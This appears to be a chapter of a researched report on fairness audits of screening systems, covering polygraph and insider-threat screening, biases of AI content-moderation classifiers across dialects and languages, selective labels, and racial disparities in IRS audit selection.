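The same arithmetic applies to polygraphs (lie detectors) and log-analysis software when they are used to look for a few spies among thousands of employees, although the two work differently. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the council thought realistic. At a setting that catches eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so 99.5% of the people who fail are innocent. Raising the threshold for failing reduces the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but eight of the ten spies then pass.

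The council did not calculate results by group, but it cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to the test in ways that look like lying. If innocent people's scores followed a bell curve and this reaction raised one group's scores by half a standard deviation, about 31% of that group's innocent members would fail at the more sensitive setting, compared with 16% of other innocent people, a ratio of 1.9. At the stricter setting, about 1.5% and 0.4% would fail, a ratio of 3.9. A stricter threshold can therefore widen the ratio even when a tool doesn't count matches.

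The council recommended that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. The Energy Department later narrowed its screening, apparently from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

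### Disputed records of who was a spy

To train or test a model, an employer needs to know which past suspects really were insiders. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in 2018 to counter Chinese espionage and technology theft, shows how hard that can be. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individual defendants. One was Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom prosecutors accused of not fully disclosing his ties to China in grant applications. They charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. A court dismissed all the charges in January 2022. Anyone compiling a list of insider cases before then might well have included him.

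The department dropped the initiative a month later. Olsen, who headed its national security division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He called the initiative "not the right approach" and said it had contributed to a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to cases linked to China. He did not concede that the department had been biased, and maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its actions.

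*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined 187 defendants in a random sample of cases charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, and inferred their ancestry from their names. Of the defendants with Chinese names, 21% were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11% of those with Western names. This gap would be expected if prosecutors charged Chinese suspects on weaker evidence. The study suggests implicit bias as one cause, but says prosecutors may also charge some suspects early for fear that they will flee abroad. It also notes that people who escape conviction aren't necessarily innocent.

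A record may stay wrong even after prosecutors drop the charges. The same study describes Sherry Chen, whom prosecutors wrongly accused of stealing government data on floods. They dropped the case, but her supervisors fired her for being untrustworthy. An employer that trained a model on past dismissals would count her as a real insider threat.

Internal investigators can distort the labels too. Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* describes a security unit in the US Commerce Department that, according to whistleblowers, habitually targeted people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent. In The Hill's *Commerce office used racial profiling operating as ‘rogue’ police force*, sources from the department say the unit's audits labelled several dismissed cases "terrorism-related". People, not a model, chose these targets, but training a model on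 the unit's files would be as risky as training one on defensive money-laundering reports.

The number of ambiguous cases may be growing. *'China Initiative 2.0'* (Seth, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, who reports a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Most have not led to an indictment. This is one lawyer's impression, but researchers who are investigated and then neither charged nor cleared have no reliable label.

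### Does hiding names remove bias?

Some insider-threat products let employers replace names with codes. TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring* argues that modern tools minimise bias by comparing behaviour with a baseline while hiding the user's identity. INSA's *New Paper Addresses Bias and Insider Threat Programs* (2022) also recommends separating data from the people who generated them, so that demographic information is less likely to influence decisions.

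Hiding names should help with one kind of bias, because an analyst who can't see a Chinese or Arabic name can't be swayed by it when choosing which alerts to pursue. But it doesn't remove the foreign calls and midnight log-ins that raised the score, which the software calculates before the analyst chooses. Hiding names also wouldn't have protected everyone at the Commerce Department, where The Hill reports that the unit targeted whole divisions with many Asian-American employees.

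Keeping someone anonymous during an investigation is also difficult. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that analysts need to know a user's role, team and projects to judge whether opening a file was suspicious. In a team of six, these details may be enough to identify the person. INSA's recommendation to standardise how analysts label incidents may matter more than anonymity.

An employer could test the benefit of hiding names by hiding them in a random half of its cases and comparing how often analysts pursue alerts about each group with and without names. It would need to record group membership where analysts can't see it.

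## Whose speech do moderation systems misjudge?

Moderation systems tend to flag harmless speech that looks like abuse. This affects speakers of African American English, people who use slurs their own community has reclaimed, and people who mention being gay, Muslim or Jewish. The systems also miss more abuse in some languages than in others. Larger models are better at telling hate from harmless speech in most of the languages researchers have tested, but barely better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters.

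Moderation systems are security tools because harassers, extremists and scammers try to evade them by disguising posts and changing their wording when a filter catches it. A platform that responds with a stricter filter will also flag more innocent people whose ordinary way of writing is rare in the model's training data.

### How the systems work

The older kind of moderation classifier learns from posts that people have rated. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one that Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The model learned which wording went with that label and then scored new comments.

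A website can delete every comment that scores above a threshold, send borderline comments to a person, or use the scores to decide what moderators read first. The same bias can have opposite effects depending on this choice. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores comments containing the word "gay" too highly. If the website deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who use the word. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner than others.

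Language models can now moderate posts using a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a post and a description of what the platform forbids, and returns the probability that the post breaks the rule. The platform can change the rule by rewriting the description, without collecting new ratings. But the model still has to interpret the policy, and may not follow it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) point out that the hate category in Meta's LlamaGuard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanises people. A slur used affectionately within a group does neither, yet LlamaGuard often flagged such uses as hate.

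### The early findings

The first version of the Wikipedia classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar proportion, roughly 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic.

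Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, to balance the most affected identity words, reduced the differences in false positive rates between words by 29% and left overall performance almost unchanged. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. They trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets rated by crowdworkers and inferred each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The classifier flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users.

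These rates probably don't apply to ordinary tweets, because the people who built the dataset searched for terms from a hate speech list. In a much larger, general collection of tweets, the classifier's average probability that a tweet was offensive was 39% for African American English and 19% for white-aligned English. Among users who reported their race, the averages were 20% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. The gap appears in all three measures, but it shrinks from fivefold in the first to about 1.5-fold in the last.

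Part of the bias came from the raters. Sap and colleagues asked a new set of crowdworkers, about 75% of them white, whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, they answered "yes" in 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect and to 30.1% when they drew attention to the author's likely race. Some raters may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if raters had wrongly labelled harmless tweets as offensive, the classifier's false positive rate would be higher than the measured 46.3%, because flags on those tweets counted as correct.

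In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of rated tweets. One classifier labeled 17.3% of tweets by likely Black users offensive, compared with 6.5% by likely white users, and most of the other comparisons also showed a higher rate for likely Black users. These are flag rates rather than error rates, because nobody had judged whether the tweets were offensive. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same potentially offensive word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

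### Identity words and dialect in current systems

Commercial services still had trouble with identity words several years later. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services during 2024. The table shows their results for Civil Comments, a collection of long comments with mostly explicit abuse, and ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set in which much of the hate is implied.

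| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Civil Comments: miss rate | ToxiGen: false positive rate | ToxiGen: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Half the texts in each dataset were hateful, so precision would be much lower on a platform where abuse is rare.

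Google's service did especially badly on texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of 400 such texts from ToxiGen. Only 200 of the 400 were harmful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a word for the dominant group with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people tended to lower it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias on this test.

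The oldest problem, flagging neutral sentences that mention a group, had become smaller in Perspective, whose early classifier Dixon and colleagues had studied. Perspective made fewer of these mistakes than the other services, but it missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, and Jigsaw is now withdrawing the service. All five services seemed to rely heavily on identity words, which would explain why they flagged harmless sentences that named a group and missed hateful ones that referred to one indirectly. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also helped hateful statements get through.

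Recent evidence on African American English is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues attributed between 1% and 7% of the false positives they examined in each service to dialect, but those percentages partly reflect how much dialect the datasets contained. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection ?* (2025) found very little dialect bias when language models judged whether a text supported or opposed something. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives an example in which five of six models preferred a standard English continuation for a sentence that began in the dialect. Neither result shows how often a moderator would wrongly flag the dialect. The 2019 gap may have narrowed, but these studies can't establish that.

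### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested a harder case, in which the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. They tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had rated each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

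No model agreed well with the majority of raters. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all scored below zero on the slur against Black people, and most did best on the slur against women. A moderator that called every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

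WildGuard, an open model, flagged every post containing reclaimed language as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check chatbot conversations, so it is poorly suited to social media, but a platform could still use it. Several of the general-purpose models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The comparison may put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the human raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, whereas the basic prompt seems to have given the models only a definition of the task. Someone who doesn't know who wrote a slur could reasonably judge it more harshly. Moderation systems often lack information about the author too, so the result is still relevant to real platforms.

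Rewriting the policy helped some models. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language was allowed. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient in general rather than better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but the change would also let more real abuse through. Adding definitions made Llama 3 and another general-purpose model, WildChat, less accurate.

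### Languages

A moderation system can support a language without moderating it well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. One set of test sentences was harmless but resembled hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The other set was hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows some results for three language models that act as safety filters.

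| Language | Qwen3Guard, small: harmless flagged / hate missed | Qwen3Guard, large: harmless flagged / hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged / hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% / 15.0% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 48.9% / 19.3% | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% |
| Arabic | 43.4% / 49.7% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% / 72.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

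These filters flagged few harmless Hindi sentences largely because they detected so little Hindi hate speech. An auditor who looked only at false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that the filters treated Hindi speakers best.

Sabadin and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. Across nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. PolyGuard did no better in those two languages, although its training data included both. Individual native speakers could tell the hateful sentences from the harmless ones, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they got right) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

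The larger model therefore reduced the disadvantage for most other languages but increased it for the two worst served. A possible reason is that developers often build multilingual training data by translating English examples, and the translations may not resemble how people write. A filter can also learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger in itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses training data designed to remove this shortcut.

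English is no longer always the safest language for chatbots. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to push into harmful answers in English than in languages with little training data. The study tested whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests, which is a different task from moderating other people's posts.

Sabadin and colleagues found that PolyGuard's miss rates differed between languages by more than chance would explain, but its false positive rates did not. Their statistics therefore support their emphasis on its unusually high miss rate in Arabic, but not on its false positive rate, which was highest in Arabic. Even if a system has the same true error rate in every language, its measured rates can be expected to differ by chance. For ten languages with 100 test sentences each and a true error rate of 10%, they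 calculate an expected gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst language.

The results also call for caution because the test sentences came from templates and the three filters are meant for requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells moderation software based on the approach the paper recommends. They did publish their code and the results for individual sentences, so others can check the figures.

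### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. BSR's 2022 assessment found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so it was much more likely to detect possible violations in Arabic before anyone reported them. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because moderators unfamiliar with it had labeled some of the training data. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

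Other causes had little to do with machine learning. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations drew on American terrorist lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas governed Gaza, so ordinary political posts there were more likely to break those rules. In one case, a contractor added #AlAqsa to a blocklist because a sanctioned armed group had a similar name. People mostly used the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

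BSR found several kinds of unintentional bias but no intentional bias. It could not calculate false positive or miss rates because nobody knew how much Arabic or Hebrew content broke the rules. Its comparison of wrongful removals per user is closer to a false positive share. A higher rate of real violations in Arabic could explain some of the difference in removals, but not the lack of a Hebrew classifier.

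Wrongful removal and missed abuse could harm the same people. Palestinians who posted in Arabic were more likely to have harmless posts removed, and incitement against them in Hebrew was more likely to stay up. A more lenient Arabic classifier would have reduced the first problem but not the second, which required a Hebrew classifier and more Hebrew-speaking moderators. It could also have left up more incitement against Israelis, some of which Meta was already missing in Arabic. BSR found that Israeli posts were wrongly removed as well. Wrongful removals also led to account penalties, which stayed in place if the user did not appeal.

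In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed by September 2022. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has not published error rates from before and after the change.

Work on a Hebrew classifier was not among the five recommendations still in progress in mid-2024, so Meta had either completed or closed it, but the final update doesn't specify which. Meta also dropped a recommendation to track how much hate speech targets each protected group, citing limited resources. Without that information, Meta will struggle to tell whether its systems protect some groups less than others.

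### Whose judgement counts as correct?

All these error rates depend on someone deciding which posts are abusive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people's identities and beliefs affect how toxic they consider a post. As Sabadin and colleagues summarise the results, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to see African American English as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these raters' judgments than to those of raters who scored low.

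Suppose a tool checks 1,000 posts written in a minority dialect. Two groups of raters, speakers of the dialect and outsiders, judge every post. They disagree about 150 posts, which the outsiders find offensive and the speakers see as friendly teasing.

| Raters' judgement | Posts | Flagged by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups find it offensive | 100 | 80 |
| Only outsiders find it offensive | 150 | 90 |
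| Neither group finds it offensive | 750 | 30 |

The same tool has different error rates depending on whose judgement is the reference. If the outsiders' judgement is the reference, 750 posts are harmless and the tool wrongly flags 30 of them, a false positive rate of 4%. If the speakers' judgement is the reference, 900 posts are harmless and the tool wrongly flags 120, or 13.3%. The miss rate falls from 32% with the outsiders' ratings (80 of 250 offensive posts) to 20% with the speakers' (20 of 100).

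Now suppose the tool has a 4% false positive rate on posts in the majority dialect, where both groups of raters agree. An audit based on outsiders' ratings would find equal false positive rates for the two dialects, but one based on speakers' ratings would find that harmless posts in the minority dialect were more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in the majority dialect.

Mixing the raters may not solve the problem. If outsiders make up three quarters of the pool and five raters chosen at random vote on each post, outsiders will have a majority on about 90% of posts. The expected false positive rate is about 5%, much closer to the outsiders' figure than to the speakers'. How researchers simplify ratings also matters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets with about four and six raters per text, and treats any score above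 zero as hateful or toxic, so a rater who mildly objects counts the same as one who finds the text vile.

In the French part of Sabadin and colleagues' study, native speakers checked sentences that the test's creators had classified as harmless and labelled 55% of them hateful. PolyGuard flagged 63% of its French sample of these sentences. All of those flags were mistakes by the creators' standard, but many may have been correct by the native speakers' standard.

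Speakers of a dialect seem to be the better judges of what a phrase means within it. When a post attacks someone outside the group, the target's view should count as well. Choosing raters from the right community still won't produce a single answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the posts that Chance and Chang used, found that members of the same community disagreed about reclaimed slurs. An audit can at least publish separate error rates for each group of raters, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of raters.

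## What if the labels and the base rates are disputed?

When the labels or base rates are disputed, a fairness audit can give the wrong answer, and may even find that the group treated worse was treated better. Most fairness audits compare a model's flags with the results of investigations, so they repeat the investigators' mistakes and miss people nobody investigated. The best remedy is to investigate some people at random. The US Internal Revenue Service does this. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used its random tax audits to help work out why it audited Black taxpayers so much more often than others. Britain's benefit department has no such programme for the advances its model screens.

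### How suspicion produces its own evidence

An agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates, a problem called selective labels. Those people are not typical, because something made them look suspicious.

Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 people a year. It covers two equally large groups, A and B, and 5% of each are committing fraud. Because of an old suspicion about B, it starts with 600 investigations there and 400 in A, choosing people at random within each group. The investigators make no mistakes, so they find 30 fraudsters in B and 20 in A. A model that treats everyone who wasn't caught as honest will estimate that fraud is 1.5 times as common in B. If the agency divides its investigations in proportion to these estimates, it will split them 600 to 400 again the next year and get the same result.

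The agency could correct this by dividing the number of fraudsters by the number of investigations, which gives 5% in both groups. But if investigators also wrongly confirm fraud for 2% of the innocent people they investigate in A and 10% in B, the same division gives 6.9% in A and 14.5% in B. If the agency then allocates each year's investigations in proportion to the previous year's confirmed cases, B's share of investigations rises from 60% to 76%, then 87%, then 93%.

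Few agencies would follow their own figures so mechanically, but *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes a similar risk at the IRS. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which scrutinises federal agencies for Congress. The IRS checks most claims for tax credits by post. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, or sends too little evidence, it counts the audit as having found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones, so it may select people who tend not to reply. GAO did not estimate how often this happens.

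For example, suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people in each of two groups, and half of those who reply have made an error. In group A, 100 people don't reply. In group B, 300 don't. Because the IRS counts unanswered audits as errors, it would record errors in 55% of A's audits and 65% of B's. GAO recommended also calculating the rate without the unanswered audits, which would give 50% for both groups. That rate is an improvement, but it could still be too low, since some people may have ignored the letter because they knew their claim was wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55% in A and from 35% to 65% in B, so we can't tell from the records which group made more errors.

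### The outcome test

An outcome test looks for bias by comparing precision between groups. If flags on group B are right less often than flags on group A, the agency is presumably flagging people in B on weaker evidence. The test is convenient because it needs only the results of investigations, not the base rates. The British department's fairness assessment of its advances model uses a version of it.

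It goes wrong if investigators are more accurate about one group than the other. In this example, a tool flags 1,000 people in each group, and investigators confirm every guilty person among them but also judge some innocent people guilty.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and confirmed | 200 | 200 |
| Innocent but confirmed | 16 (2% of the innocent) | 80 (10% of the innocent) |
| Innocent and cleared | 784 | 720 |
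| Recorded precision | 21.6% | 28% |
| True precision | 20% | 20% |

The flags were equally reliable for both groups, but innocent people in B were five times as likely to be wrongly confirmed. The agency's flags therefore appear to be right more often in B, so the outcome test would suggest that the agency had been lenient towards B. Counting false positives would be just as misleading, as in the money-laundering example.

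The outcome test can also fail when every label is correct. A threshold determines how the tool treats borderline cases, but precision is an average over everyone it flags. Suppose a tool flags anyone with at least a 30% risk of wrongdoing. In group A, half the people it flags have a 35% risk and half have a 90% risk, so its precision is 62.5%. In group B, half have a 35% risk and half have a 40% risk, so its precision is 37.5%. The tool would appear too harsh on B under the outcome test, although it applied the same threshold to everyone. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

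The same problem can hide a real double standard. If the threshold were 30% in A but 20% in B, and the flagged people were split evenly between risks of 35% and 65% in A and between risks of 25% and 75% in B, precision would be 50% in both groups.

Comparing only the people just above the threshold would avoid this, but there may be few of them, and an outsider would need the scores. In the first of these examples, the precision in B is 0.6 times the precision in A, close to the 0.58 that the British department reported for people aged 55 to 65. A single threshold applied to accurate scores could produce the department's figure, so that figure is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears.

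### Whom the IRS audits

Elzayn and colleagues analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 ordinary IRS audits of those returns. They also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. In a random audit, the IRS checks almost every line of the return, which gives a much better idea of how much tax people fail to report when nobody suspects them.

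The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and gave their main results as ranges. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the lower end of that range, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

Most of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. In 2014 the IRS audited about 1.45% of returns that claimed the credit and 0.31% of those that didn't. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap. Around 70% came from unequal audit rates among claimants, since Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share between 32% and 83%.

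Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits. Audit rates were especially high for single men with dependents, at 7.73% for Black claimants and 3.46% for others.

The IRS did not use race to select returns, and software chose most of the EITC audits without human review. Black claimants did tend to underreport more tax than other claimants, which might seem to explain the gap. To check, Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts. For each racial group, they calculated

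audit rate at a given level = overall audit rate × (share of audited returns at that level ÷ share of all returns at that level).

Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of the audited returns are correct, compared with 60% of all the group's returns. The false positive rate, which is the share of people with correct returns who are audited, is then 3% × 20/60, or 1%. Few agencies can calculate this rate, which requires random audits to estimate the share of all returns that are correct.

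Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreporting, including among people who had underreported nothing. The true gap among honest claimants may be larger than the estimate. When the IRS disallows an honest person's claim because they didn't reply, the IRS records them as having underreported, and this probably happens to Black claimants more often.

### What the IRS was looking for

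Some taxpayers underpay by claiming credits they aren't entitled to, and others by leaving out income. The IRS's main program for selecting EITC returns looked for the first kind of error. To test whether this mattered, the researchers treated the randomly audited returns as representative of the whole population. They ranked the EITC returns by different targets and selected the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate, once with perfect knowledge of each return and once with predictions from a machine-learning model.

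| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the model's target reversed the disparity. The model selected Black claimants 2.6 times as often as others when its target was overclaimed credits, and about a quarter as often when its target was all underreported tax.

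The kinds of errors people make explain this. A child counts towards the credit only if the child is related to the claimant and lives with the claimant for more than half the year. Random audits found that 27% to 31% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 15% to 16% of others. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. These errors greatly affect the size of credits, but the loss can't exceed the maximum credit, which was $6,143 for the EITC in 2014.

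Underreported income has no such limit. The largest sums involved people who earned substantial business income but reported so little that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. When returns were chosen with perfect knowledge, those chosen for total underreporting were missing an average of $22,578, compared with $9,595 for those chosen for overclaimed credits.

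So neither group had a higher base rate of wrongdoing in general. Black claimants were more likely to claim a child wrongly and less likely to hide a large business income. An agency that defends a disparity by pointing to base rates should explain why it chose to look for that kind of wrongdoing.

Prediction errors added to the gap. The audit rates would have differed by 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits and by 1.75 points with predictions. The actual difference was 1.96 points. One possible cause is that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a valid claim harder to verify.

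The IRS's exact methods are confidential, so the machine-learning model is only a stand-in for them, though a fairly convincing one because it used much the same data and produced a similar gap. The earlier version of the study found that predicting whether someone had underreported at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers, while predicting the amount selected fewer. In the published version, a similar choice between predicting errors and dollars did not seem to drive the disparity when the target was overclaimed credits.

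Looking for total underreporting would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to about $345. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and the share of audits involving such income would rise from 3% to 93%. Average underreporting on the selected returns would rise by about $4,200, so the switch looks worthwhile if the number of audits stays the same.

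It looks less attractive with a fixed budget, because the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits and each would find less than twice as much. This comparison is rough, since an agency doing fewer audits could pick the largest cases, and cheap postal audits may miss some errors that a random audit would find. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

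### What has changed since

The head of the IRS acknowledged the disparities in May 2023. In a letter to Congress that September, the IRS (2023) announced that it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also promised to publish the results of two pilots of new selection methods.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), describes what followed. In 2024 the IRS began using a new scoring model for EITC returns. Of two pilots, one was to test a machine-learning model as a replacement for the existing rules on who qualifies for credits, and the other looks for doubtful business expenses, partly to explore the study's finding about complex returns. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents.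 The gaps in that information shrank considerably for mothers but remained large for fathers, especially Black and Hispanic fathers.

The biggest change was in the number of audits. The division responsible for most EITC audits started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. This spared many honest people of every race, but it would not by itself change the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results on race yet and had set no goals for reducing the disparity, though the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

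An advisory subcommittee on audit disparities adds, in a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), that in one stream of cases the IRS now picks the most productive returns as they arrive, rather than a fixed number. Whether this helps depends on how the IRS measures productivity. If it still counts an unanswered letter to a taxpayer as a success, the change could worsen the disparities.

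It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Staff cuts have since reduced enforcement generally. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. According to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026), audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, as scrutiny of wealthy filers declined. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus on the highest and lowest earners.

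Pressure to check credits may also be growing. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025.

Fewer audits also mean fewer labels. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that the agency may not have enough data on audit outcomes to train new models or update old ones. An outdated model would still reflect investigations from earlier years.

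### Random audits

Random audits deal with selective labels directly, because the agency chooses whom to investigate at random. It can use the results to estimate each group's base rate and, combined with the model's flags, each group's miss rate. The IRS carried out about 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year during the period studied, roughly one for every 10,000 returns.

Even a large programme may include too few people from a small group to measure that group's fraud rate reliably. To have a good chance of distinguishing a fraud rate of 2% from one of 4%, an agency needs about 1,100 random cases from each group. Nearly all of those people will be innocent, and a detailed investigation will burden them. Random selection at least distributes that burden by chance rather than by suspicion, and the agency can reduce it by paying people on time while it checks.

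Random selection doesn't correct for investigators' bias. With the error rates in the first example, investigators doing random audits would report fraud among 6.9% of group A and 14.5% of group B, although the true rate in both is 5%. Random selection also leaves some doubt about the total amount of fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, a range that has to allow for undetected fraud and income in the shadow economy. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the IRS has also delayed its latest estimate of all unpaid tax.

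Britain's benefits department, the DWP, knows less about the advances it pays. It has no "formal random enquiry programme" for them, according to Schofield's December 2025 letter, so it infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics. It estimated £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25, so fraud could have disappeared or tripled over those three years.

Schofield argues that fraud controls have worked, and an older figure in the letter supports this better than these ranges do. The National Audit Office reported fraudulent advances worth £100 million to £150 million over 18 months, or about £67 million to £100 million a year, which is entirely above the latest range. The 2021–22 estimate used a broader definition than the audit office did, so the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the fall.

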